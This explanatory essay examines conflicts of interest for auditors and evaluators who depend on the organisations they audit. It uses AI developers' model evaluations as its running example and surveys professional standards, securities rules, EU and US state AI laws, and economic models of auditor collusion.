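# Auditors who also work for the organisation they audit

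## Who audits their own employer, and what can go wrong

Many organisations rely for some of their checking on people who depend on them: employees, contractors, and outsiders who work on their premises under their rules. For example, an engineer at a company that develops AI models may have to test a new model the company wants to release next month and advise whether it is safe enough. She is paid partly in company shares, which will probably gain value if the release goes well and lose some if she asks for a delay. Her manager and most of her colleagues own shares too.

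None of this makes her dishonest, and she may give the same advice as an outsider with no shares. But nobody outside the company can confirm that, and she cannot fully confirm it herself, because people often misjudge what influences them.

Her tests are known as model evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to find out what it can do, for instance in hacking or biology, or to catch behaviour such as lying. The results can go into a risk report, where the developer sets out what dangers its models could pose, what evidence and safeguards it relies on, and how serious it judges the remaining risk to be. Test results rarely settle these questions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems,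 told NPR that it is very hard to make sure the results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. The engineer therefore has to interpret them, and her interests can influence how she does so.

### Why organisations use insiders at all

An insider knows more and sees problems earlier. An engineer who audits her own company has audit access, which is permission to see records, systems or people closed to others, granted so that the holder can check the organisation. She can read the training logs, ask a colleague why somebody reran a test, and notice a bad result in the week it appears. Someone without that access has to rely on whatever the company publishes, perhaps months later. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld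 negative findings. They also point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. An auditor who is there all the time is better placed to keep up with those changes.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, draws an analogy with banking. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, an article in the French trade publication Clubic, the company reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any observer, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator and have legal authority to enter, while an AI developer chooses whom to invite.

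Brundage and colleagues also want auditors with deep access, but they want them to be independent third parties, because companies "checking their own homework" have a mixed record in other industries. Nobody in this debate disputes that a good audit needs inside knowledge, but people disagree about how much dependence on the audited body is acceptable to get it.

### Four positions

People who audit an organisation from the inside commonly hold one of four positions. These differ in who pays the auditor, who can dismiss them, who grants them access and who receives their findings.

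| Position | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who grants access | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The employer | The employer | The employer, on the board's authority | The board, and senior management |
| Delegated employee | The employer | The employer; the regulator can only withdraw the authorisation | The employer | The regulator, often after the employer |
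| Secondee or contractor with a second affiliation | The home organisation, the host, or both | The host can end the placement; the home organisation can end the job | The host | The host; the home organisation if the contract allows |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside body, from donations or from the developer's fees | The outside body; the developer can end the access | The developer | The outside body, and the public after any redactions |

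An internal auditor is an employee who checks the employer's own controls and reports to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design, in which auditors have a direct line to the board and, in principle, unrestricted access to internal information. The line to the board matters because it bypasses the managers whose work is under review. The engineer with the shares has no such line. She reports to a manager who may also answer for the release date, so calling her an internal auditor would overstate her protection. Companies can also outsource some or all of the function. Gomez and colleagues compare an in-house team, an outside provider, and a mixture of the two under an in-house head of audit. They find that in-house auditors expose fewer secrets but raise more doubts about independence.

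A delegated employee is a company employee whom a regulator has authorised to make approvals on its behalf, as the US Federal Aviation Administration has done with staff of the aircraft maker Boeing. The regulator can withdraw this authority if she approves too freely. But the company pays her and decides on her promotion, her workload and whether she keeps her job, so it could penalise her for approving too slowly.

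A secondee is on temporary loan from another organisation, and a contractor may serve several clients at once, so their conflicts of interest can come from outside the organisation they audit. A consultant on loan from a firm that hopes to sell the host other services has a reason to please the host, even if the host has no say over her salary. A large company that works as an evaluator can have a similar conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the evaluation work of the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

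An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer and has access to its internal systems, but an outside body employs her, so the developer cannot fire her. The best-known example is at Anthropic, where METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, has placed a team. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, though the companies do give it large amounts of free model usage.

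Yet an embedded evaluator depends on the developer for nearly everything except her salary. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes company hardware, office space and employee-level access, meaning roughly the same access as the developer's own staff doing similar work. The developer chooses who gets these and on what terms they may publish. METR can publish subject to redactions, while evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need the company's approval. An embedded evaluator who angers the developer keeps her salary but may lose the access she needs to do the work.

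### Independence, conflicts of interest and the usual safeguards

Auditors distinguish independence from objectivity. *Independence* means that the audited body does not control the auditor's position. An auditor whom the chief executive cannot sack or reassign has considerable independence. *Objectivity* is the auditor's unbiased state of mind. An engineer has it if she would give the same advice about a rival's model as about her employer's. The factsheet *Internal Audit Independence and Objectivity*, from the Australian institute of internal auditors (IIA-Australia), attributes independence to structure and objectivity to the person.

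Independence and objectivity are linked, however. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, cites an international definition of independence as freedom from conditions that may impair unbiased work. On that definition, independence is a means to objectivity. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so the rules govern the auditor's position instead. They will sometimes give the wrong result, because an engineer with shares in the organisation may be scrupulously fair, and an outsider without any may have made up his mind before he arrived.

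A *conflict of interest* is a tie or incentive that could sway a person's judgement, whether or not it does. The conflict is actual when the tie exists and bears on the judgement being made, as the engineer's shares do. It is apparent when a reasonable outsider would suspect a tie that does not exist. For example, the engineer might have sold her shares last year while the company's website still lists her as a shareholder. An apparent conflict does not affect her judgement, but it can make her report useless because readers will discount it.

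AI developers already accept a demanding standard of independence for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The engineer fails all of these requirements, as would almost any employee with shares. An embedded evaluator who works on a company laptop meets the financial requirements more easily than the operational one.

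Four safeguards come up throughout the subject. Their names are less familiar than the ideas.

- *Recusal* means withdrawing a person from a particular audit or decision because of a conflict of interest. The engineer helped to train this model, so someone from another team judges it.
- A *cooling-off period* is a fixed time that must pass between working on or for something and auditing it, or the reverse. After leaving the training team, the engineer might wait a year before she audits its work. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions between AI companies and audit bodies, and the reason for the second direction is plain enough: an evaluator who hopes to join the developer next spring has a conflict of interest now.
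- An *information barrier* is a rule or technical control that keeps what one team learns from reaching another. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, Clubic reports, cannot see the work of the METR team inside the company.
- A *redaction right* is the audited body's right to remove specified kinds of information from a report before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

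Recusal and cooling-off periods protect the auditor's judgement. Information barriers and redaction rights mainly protect the audited organisation's secrets, and they help the audit only because the organisation might refuse access without them. Limits on redaction rights help the reader. In this case, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material.

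### Four ways an audit can fail

Outsiders usually don't notice when an audit goes wrong. A reassuring report, or no report at all, can have several causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

An auditor may leave some risks untested. Our engineer runs every test on her list for hacking and biology, but skips another test that nobody asked for and that she suspects would turn out badly. More often, probably, risks go untested because someone else has set a narrow scope. Gomez and colleagues observe that outside checks on AI developers concentrate on narrow technical matters and mostly don't cover the risks from a company's own use of its models before release. Even an independent auditor with a narrow brief will miss what lies outside it.

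An auditor who works for the organisation she audits may examine the evidence but judge it leniently. This is hard to detect without a second judge who has seen much the same evidence. METR has sometimes been that judge. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that AI systems take over AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, it thought that a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the framing questionable. METR could go into such detail because it had seen more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it had seen, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

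The reviewers and the company were closer to agreement on the next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither disagreement proves that Anthropic's staff went easy on their employer, because competent people can read thin evidence differently. Still, in both cases the company's reading was the more favourable to itself, as a conflict of interest would predict. Recusal and cooling-off periods are meant to prevent this kind of bias by assigning the judgement to someone else.

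Auditors sometimes find a problem and do not report it, and fear is one cause. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni, who has a stake in the dispute, also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals will have discouraged reporting, whatever the reason for them.

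For outside evaluators, the obstacle is more likely to be a contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a contract that can stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A firm bound by such terms could investigate thoroughly and reach severe conclusions without the public knowing.

Finally, the organisation may ignore the auditor's report. The engineer recommends in writing that the company delay, but her manager leaves the recommendation out of the summary for senior management. A direct line to the board is meant to prevent this, though the board can ignore a report too. Embedded evaluators face the same problem on a larger scale. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes work with an outside evaluator, but NPR notes that this step is voluntary, so the companies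 still decide whether to act on a bad finding. Redaction can also weaken a report's effect. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk at Anthropic, but a legislator who cannot see most of the evidence behind them has to take them on trust, and may be unwilling to do so.

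## What professional standards and laws require

Internal auditors, accountants and inspectors have long had written rules about ties to the bodies they audit. Rules for auditors of AI systems are much newer, and several American states passed theirs only in 2026. The old and new rules cover much the same ties, such as a job, an investment, a fee or the auditor's own earlier work. They differ in which ties they forbid, for how long, and whether anyone can grant an exception.

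### Internal auditors

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) are the profession's own rules. They apply to anyone who provides internal audit services, whether as an employee or under contract. The Standards use "must" for unconditional requirements and "should" for practices that the Institute prefers but does not require. Much of the text on pay and personal relationships is advice rather than a requirement.

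The reporting line is the main protection for independence. The head of internal audit, formally the chief audit executive, answers directly to the board. The board authorises her appointment and removal and meets her without managers present. For everyday administration, she often answers to a manager, preferably the chief executive. At least once a year, she must confirm her team's independence to the board and report any incident that may have compromised it. The Institute's examples include managers narrowing a scope that the board has approved, withholding records, pressing auditors to change a finding, or cutting the budget until the team cannot do its work.

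Managers still keep some influence. The board only has to give senior management "input" on the head of audit's pay and performance review, so executives whose work she examines may have a large say in her salary. She and the board can also agree to do without one of the conditions in the Standards, provided she documents why and what will replace it. If she thinks the condition is necessary and the board or senior management still refuses it, she may conclude that her team does not conform to the Standards, and an outside quality assessor should be able to see the reasons. That is embarrassing for the company, but no one is forced to change anything.

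Under Standard 2.2, internal auditors must not assess specific activities for which they were previously responsible. The concern is what the Institute calls self-review bias, a lack of critical perspective on one's own work that leads people to overlook their mistakes. The duty to refrain has no time limit, but the Institute presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if the responsibility fell within the previous 12 months. After that, someone has to assess whether it is impaired.

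The Institute's rules on advice are looser. An auditor may advise on her old work if she discloses her past role to the person requesting the advice before she accepts. The 12-month rule is stricter for the head of audit. If she temporarily runs another department, an independent third party must provide any assurance on that department while she runs it and for 12 months afterwards. The Institute adds that doubts may last longer, and that she should discuss with the board whether 12 months is enough.

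Auditors who notice something that may impair their objectivity must tell the head of audit or a supervisor. If the head of audit finds that it is affecting the work, she must discuss it with the managers under audit, the board or senior management. She can move the auditor to other work, postpone the audit, change its scope, or have an outside firm perform or supervise it. If objectivity only appears to be impaired, she may explain to the managers why the risk is small, record the decision and continue the audit. The duty to disclose continues after the audit ends, so a conflict discovered later can raise doubts about whether to rely on the report.

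All of this happens inside the organisation. The Standards protect a board that wants to know how far it can trust its own auditors, but they give much less protection to customers or legislators, who may never learn that a conflict existed.

The Standards forbid gifts that may impair an auditor's objectivity. They also require auditors to avoid conflicts of interest, and the accompanying advice lists investments as a possible conflict. The head of audit should guard against pay schemes that distort judgement, such as measuring an auditor's performance by the revenue growth of the activity she audits. An engineer with shares in her employer is in a similar position.

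### Accountants who audit listed companies

The US rules for outside accountants protect investors, who cannot inspect a company's books themselves. The main text is Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), the rule aims to ensure that auditors are independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the accountant capable of impartial judgement. The rule also sets specific restrictions on investments, employment, business relationships and certain services other than auditing. The introductory note in Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* explains that these restrictions apply the general standard to particular circumstances. A tie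 that is not listed can therefore still disqualify an auditor.

The accounting firm, the members of the audit team and their immediate families may not own even one share in the client. Owning a share breaks the rule even if nobody shows that it affected the audit.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Section 206 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The SEC's rule extends this to anyone from the audit team who takes a "financial reporting oversight role" at the client, meaning a position with influence over the financial statements. A 2003 staff answer in the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*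 gives the period as one year before audit procedures begin. PwC's *Employment relationships* reproduces the rest of the answer, in which the staff explain that the restriction is not limited to jobs at the parent company that issues the shares. This prevents a company from avoiding the rule by hiring its auditor into a subsidiary.

The penalty falls on the accounting firm, which loses its independence and therefore the client. The firm thus has a strong reason to watch where its staff go. The rule has narrow exceptions. It does not cover anyone who spent ten hours or less on the audit, unless that person was one of its two most senior partners. In an emergency, the board's audit committee can allow an appointment if it decides that doing so serves investors.

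An employee who leaves a company to join its audit firm may not take part in or influence an audit of any period during which she worked for the company. For example, if she joins the firm in January, she must stay out of the audit of the previous year, even if that audit runs into the spring.

Even an auditor with no shares and no job offer can become too comfortable with a client. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) describes how the SEC addresses this by requiring rotation. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave a client after five years and stay away for five, while other team members must leave after seven years and stay away for two. Congress had considered requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry it required only the people to change. In 2011 James Doty, chair of the Public Company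 Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects these auditors, said the board would consider firm rotation, citing cases in which auditors had let companies backdate major contracts. The PCAOB never adopted the idea.

A firm can audit the same company for decades, and the company pays its fees throughout. The rules forbid a junior accountant at the firm to own even one share in that client, though the client's fees may support her whole office.

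### Inspection bodies and online platforms

ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect products and installations, grades independence instead of setting one threshold. Its 2012 edition distinguishes three types of inspection body:

- Type A is independent of everyone involved with the items it inspects. Neither the body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain them.
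- Type B is a separate, identifiable part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation. Its inspectors work apart from the staff who design or make the items.
- Type C also sits inside an organisation that designs or makes such items, but it need not be a separate unit and may inspect for outside customers.

Even in a Type C body, the person who designed or built an item may not inspect it, unless a regulation explicitly allows this and the exception does not compromise the result. This requirement is easy to meet, since a close colleague may do the inspection, but the restriction on the designer or builder is permanent. American aviation law is more permissive in another respect, since it allows delegated employees.

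With grading, a customer who sees "Type B" on a report knows that the inspector works for the organisation under inspection, and can decide how much that matters. AI developers have no equivalent label for their own evaluation teams.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for audits whose reports are meant for the public. Very large online platforms and search engines must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditing organisation must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit. It must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards, which limits the temptation to write a lenient report in the hope of a consulting contract. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The report must contain a declaration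 of interests.

### New laws on AI auditors

California enacted two connected laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems, and SB 813 sets up official recognition for organisations that assess AI risks.

According to the official summary of AB 1405, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. A registered auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. She also may not conduct the audit if she has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" her independence or objectivity. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the matter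 to the state's Attorney General.

Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed her in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job there within 12 months after the audit. The summary of the enacted law mentions neither ban. On employment, it describes only the rule against job talks during the audit and the general test of reasonableness. An auditor could apparently apply for a job with the developer within days of finishing her report, unless her hope of doing so already counted as a tie. The change also gives former employees more flexibility, but it removes a rule that readers could have checked by comparing two dates.

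Licensed accountants may be exempt from some of these requirements, including those on independence, if they meet certain conditions. California's accountancy board would then investigate complaints about them. The exemption makes sense if accountants' own rules are at least as strict, and their rules on share ownership are. But accountants' rules were written for audits of financial statements, and it is less clear how they apply to an accounting firm that helped a developer design its safety tests.

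The effect of AB 1405 depends on which audits it covers. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the 2025 draft defined a covered audit as one that a state law requires from an independent third-party auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party". Under those definitions, the law would not cover a developer's employee who tests its models for internal use, or most of the work that evaluators now do by invitation.

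California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate them, and must convene working groups on standards and criteria. Recognised organisations will report annually to the agency and the legislature. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law the first of its kind in the country.

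In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that applicants must demonstrate independence to be recognised as verification organisations, but that developers don't have to hire one. An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong incentive to do so. If a certified AI model injured someone and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this provision, which weakens demand for verification but also removes a reason for developers to look for the most lenient verifier.

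Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law, SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have their catastrophic risk assessments audited every year from 2028. The auditors must be qualified professionals and independent third parties, so a developer's own staff cannot do the audits. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five verification organisations, and Virginia has asked a state commission whether such organisations would be useful. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

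Other laws and codes rely less on auditors. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, mainly relies on developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A signatory can go without these evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception shows how scarce evaluators are, but it could also reward a developer for not searching very hard.

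### Voluntary standards for AI evaluation

Because the laws leave so much open, voluntary standards and contracts currently set most of the terms for outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires that evaluators' pay not depend on the results and that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It also protects their freedom to choose their own methods, so the developer does not decide which tests count.

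Brundage and colleagues propose going further than pay that is independent of the result, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract, or her access, if her report is harsh. They want research into payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company, and progress towards such models by the end of 2026. They also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on a single client. In other fields, the limit for one client is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold for AI may have to be higher, because there are so few leading AI developers that a specialist firm could hardly stay below that limit.

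The proposal's rule on shares depends on a person's role in the audit. A lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the developer she audits and should disclose indirect conflicts, such as shares in another company that owns part of it. Other team members may hold equity if they disclose it. The proposal's main text says individual auditors should have no direct financial stake at all, but its footnotes relax this. Many of the best-qualified people hold shares in AI companies, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Former employees may also find it hard to sell their shares quickly when the company is private.

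Brundage and colleagues are also flexible about cooling-off periods and do not fix a length. If a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task while somebody else leads the audit. Any departure from normal practice needs a justification and prominent disclosure. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

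They also reject the idea that an internal audit team can give outsiders credible assurance on its own, however well it follows its profession's rules. This is consistent with the Institute's Standards, whose main purpose is to inform the board and management.

Many of these protections have to go into a contract when evaluators work inside a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends terms on access, security, independence and legal protection, and warns that a developer could undermine evaluators' independence if it has too much control over their notes and records. One safeguard is rotating evaluators, which can reduce their familiarity with the developer and the risk that they come to share its point of view.

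### The main rules compared

The table leaves out laws such as SB 813 and Illinois' SB 315, which mainly set out who may verify AI systems or which developers need an audit. The last row is a proposal and is not binding.

| Rule | Who is bound | Ties it bars | Look-back | What must be disclosed | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Internal Auditors, Standards 2.2 and 2.3 | Anyone who provides internal audit services | Former responsibility for the audited activity; gifts that may impair objectivity | 12 months for the presumption; no limit on the duty to refrain | Any impairment, to the head of audit and then to managers or the board | The head of audit decides how to manage an unavoidable conflict, in discussion with managers or the board |
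| SEC Rule 2-01 and Sarbanes-Oxley section 206 | Accounting firms that audit listed companies | Direct investments; current jobs with the client; recent audit staff in senior finance roles there | One year for auditors who join the client; the whole audited period for client staff who join the firm | Relationships that bear on independence, to the audit committee, under a separate PCAOB rule | The audit committee, in an emergency, for auditors who join the client |
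| ISO/IEC 17020, Type C | Inspection bodies of this type | Inspecting an item one designed or built | No time limit | The type of inspection body | A regulation must explicitly allow it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Organisations that audit very large platforms | Related non-audit services; fees that depend on the result; more than ten years with one platform | 12 months before the audit, and 12 months after it | A declaration of interests in the report | Nobody, under the article itself |
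| California AB 1405, from the official summary | Registered AI auditors, from 2029 | Job talks during the audit; ties reasonably expected to impair independence | No fixed period in the summary | Specified information, to the state agency | No waiver in the summary; some accountants are exempt |
| Brundage and colleagues | Nobody yet | Direct equity for lead auditors; pay that depends on the result | A cooling-off period of no fixed length | Equity held by other team members; other financial ties; departures from normal practice | Not specified; a departure needs a public justification |

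### An engineer audits her own safeguard

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer builds a filter in March to block requests for help making biological weapons. In October the company wants to audit whether the filter works. She knows it better than anyone, and the company asks her to do the audit.

If she has since moved to the company's internal audit team, she must recuse herself. Only seven months have passed, so the Institute's presumption applies, even if she would be unusually hard on her own work. The 12 months start when her responsibility for the filter ends, so if she kept maintaining it until June, the presumption lasts until the following June. The head of audit can give the job to a colleague, hire an outside firm, or postpone the audit. Waiting until the 12 months are over would avoid the presumption, but the company would rely on an unaudited filter for most of a year.

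The colleague who takes over can and probably should interview the engineer. She can explain why she chose a certain threshold and which attacks worried her, as long as the colleague decides what to test and what the results mean. She may also lead an audit of something she never worked on, such as who can copy the company's model files. If she owns shares in the company, she would need to tell the head of audit, who would have to decide whether they matter for that audit.

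Under the Type C rules for inspection bodies, her colleague could inspect the filter immediately, but she could not inspect it in October or even in ten years. If the company wanted to call the inspection independent under the Type A rules, he could not inspect it either, because his employer made the filter.

Suppose she left the developer in June and joined an outside audit firm. Under the earlier drafts of AB 1405, she could not have audited the developer until the following June, whatever the subject. Under the enacted law, going by its summary, it would depend on whether a reasonable person would expect her ties to impair her independence. They surely would if she audited her own filter. If she audited the model files, the answer is uncertain and may depend on whether she still holds shares in the developer or hopes to return. The law's requirements for registered auditors don't start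 until 2029, so it would not restrain her in October 2026.

Brundage and colleagues would not let her lead any audit of the developer while she held its shares. They might let her join as a subcontractor with a narrow task, if the firm disclosed her shares and explained why it needed somebody who had left the developer so recently. This exception limits only how much of the audit she does, so the firm would still need a separate rule to keep her away from the filter, since testing it could be described as a narrow technical task.

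The rules for listed companies do not cover weapons filters, but they would apply in a similar case. If she had built the software that records a listed company's sales, then joined the firm that audits it in June, she could not take part in the audit of that year's accounts. She could normally help to audit the following year's accounts, even if the company still used her software. The SEC's employment rule depends on when she worked for the company, whereas the Institute's rule depends on whether she was responsible for the activity being audited.

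Who she worked for when she built the filter also matters. If she built it in March as a consultant from the audit firm, the conflict of interest extends to every auditor in the firm. Under the Digital Services Act, a firm that had sold a platform such a service would have to wait 12 months before auditing the same matters. Sending a different employee would not help, because the firm would still be judging work it had sold.

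The rules differ partly because they are written for different readers of an audit. A board can ask how its auditor is managing a conflict of interest and replace her if it is not satisfied. Investors and the public cannot, so the rules written for them rely more on fixed bans and apply to whole firms. The supply of replacements also matters. A large accounting firm has thousands of people who never worked for the client, but few people can test a biological weapons filter well, and some of them helped to build one.

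In what is probably the most common version of the case, the engineer works on the developer's evaluation team, not in internal audit or at an outside firm, and her manager asks her to test the filter she built before a release. The Institute's Standards do not apply unless the company counts this as internal audit. The rules for accountants do not apply either, and California's law would not apply if it kept the definitions in the 2025 draft. Unless the company has its own policy on this, she can test the filter and declare it sound without disclosing that she built it.

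### Barring a tie or managing it

A rule that *bars* a tie disqualifies anyone who has it, whether or not it affected them. The SEC's ban on owning a client's shares is an example. A rule that *manages* a tie lets the person continue under conditions, such as disclosure, a narrower role or a second reviewer. The Institute's 12-month presumption is close to a bar, while its rules on advice and apparent conflicts manage the tie.

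Bars on auditors who own shares in the organisation or work for it are easy to check, because an outsider with access to the share register and employment records can reach the same answer as the company. They also work when an auditor wrongly believes she is impartial. And they are harder to negotiate away. If a release is two weeks off and only one engineer understands the filter that needs auditing, any company can find a good reason to let her audit it just this once. Under a fixed rule, the company has to plan months ahead for someone else to do the audit.

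Bars exclude people who would have judged fairly, and sometimes the people who know most. They also treat similar people differently. The Institute's presumption covers an engineer who stopped work on the filter 11 months ago but not one who stopped 13 months ago, though the two probably feel much the same about it. If a bar excludes too many experts, companies have a reason to put an eligible person's name on the report and let an excluded person do the work.

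Managing conflicts of interest keeps that expertise and allows the remedy to match the size of the problem. An engineer who owns a few hundred dollars of shares and works on one part of an audit, under a lead who owns none, poses little threat to the result. Disclosure at least warns the reader. METR, for example, commits to disclosing in its company assessments any conflict it has not been able to mitigate.

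How well a conflict of interest is managed depends on who manages it. In a company's internal audit team, that is the head of audit, who has a plan to complete and limited staff. Disclosure also has a weakness, because readers still don't know how large the bias is. A legislator who learns that two of five evaluators own shares in the developer cannot tell whether to discount the findings slightly or ignore them, and she may have no other report to use.

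The better choice depends on the tie and on how easily someone else could do the work. The case for a fixed ban is strong for people who would be auditing their own former work, because the company usually has another competent engineer and the excluded one can still answer questions. The disappearance of the 12-month bans from the summary of AB 1405 therefore looks like a loss. A ban on owning shares is harder to justify because so many qualified people own them. Until there are more qualified people, it seems reasonable to bar lead auditors from owning shares and require the other auditors to disclose theirs, provided the disclosure is public.

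Neither method does much to reduce an auditor's dependence on the developer's fees or goodwill. Recusal cannot help when a firm depends on one developer's contracts, because everyone at the firm has the same reason to keep that developer happy. The remedy is to change who pays the firm and who can end its access, but under most of the rules above, the audited company still pays the firm and can still end its access.

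## A model of the trade-off and the experiments that test it

An insider usually sees more than an outsider and has more reason to keep quiet about it. Whether she is the better auditor depends on how large each difference is and on whether anyone checks her. Since the 1980s, economists have studied this problem with models in which an auditor can make a secret deal with the manager under audit. A large field experiment in India tested some remedies on working auditors. But laboratory experiments suggest that many lenient auditors may have made no deal and may sincerely believe their verdicts.

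### Secret deals in theory

The economist Jean Tirole set out the basic model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner hires a manager to run a business and a supervisor to watch him. The manager knows something that the owner does not, such as how easy the work is. If it is easy, he can do it with little effort, pretend it was hard, and collect the pay for hard work. Economists call this gain his *information rent*. He would lose the rent if the supervisor found and reported proof that the work was easy, so he has a reason to offer her part of it for hiding the proof.

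*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) applies this to auditors. Suppose the rent is worth $10,000 and the auditor finds proof with probability *p*. She cannot forge proof, but she can claim she found nothing, and the manager would pay up to $10,000 for that. Secret payments are awkward to make, so only a share *k* of their value reaches her. If *k* is 0.5, his best offer is worth $5,000 to her, and the owner can match it by promising her a $5,000 reward for proof.

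Without an auditor, the owner loses the full $10,000 whenever the work is easy. With an auditor who finds proof 80 per cent of the time, she usually pays the $5,000 reward instead, and her average loss falls to $6,000. Before the auditor's salary, the saving is the rent multiplied by *p*(1 − *k*). An outsider who finds proof only 40 per cent of the time, but whom nobody can bribe, saves her exactly as much. An insider who finds everything saves her nothing if the manager's favours reach the insider at full value. (This sum holds the manager's output fixed, whereas in Suzuki's model the owner adjusts the output too.)

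The manager pays no bribe in this version, because the owner always matches his offer to the auditor. Real owners may choose not to match it. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider an owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To prevent all collusion, she would have to reward honest auditors for refusing bribes they would have refused anyway. She may tolerate some collusion if those rewards would cost her more than the damage dishonest auditors do.

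The comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), an earlier paper by the same economists, Kofman and Lawarrée. In its model, the owner can choose internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, or external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. Collusion is possible because audits are imperfect. The owner's best contract may involve sending in external auditors at random.

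They also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But a harsher punishment also raises the bribe the manager is willing to offer. A company that threatens to dismiss any manager with a failed safety audit gives its managers more reason to pressure the auditor, so it would have to strengthen her incentives too.

The model assumes rather than shows that outsiders are more honest. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) say in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* that the external auditor in their earlier work never colludes "by assumption". The insider's advantage in that work is that she costs nothing, not that she has better access. Suzuki describes the trade-off over access more directly when he discusses the traditional auditors of Japanese companies, who can see a great deal inside the firm but whose independence from its managers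 is doubtful.

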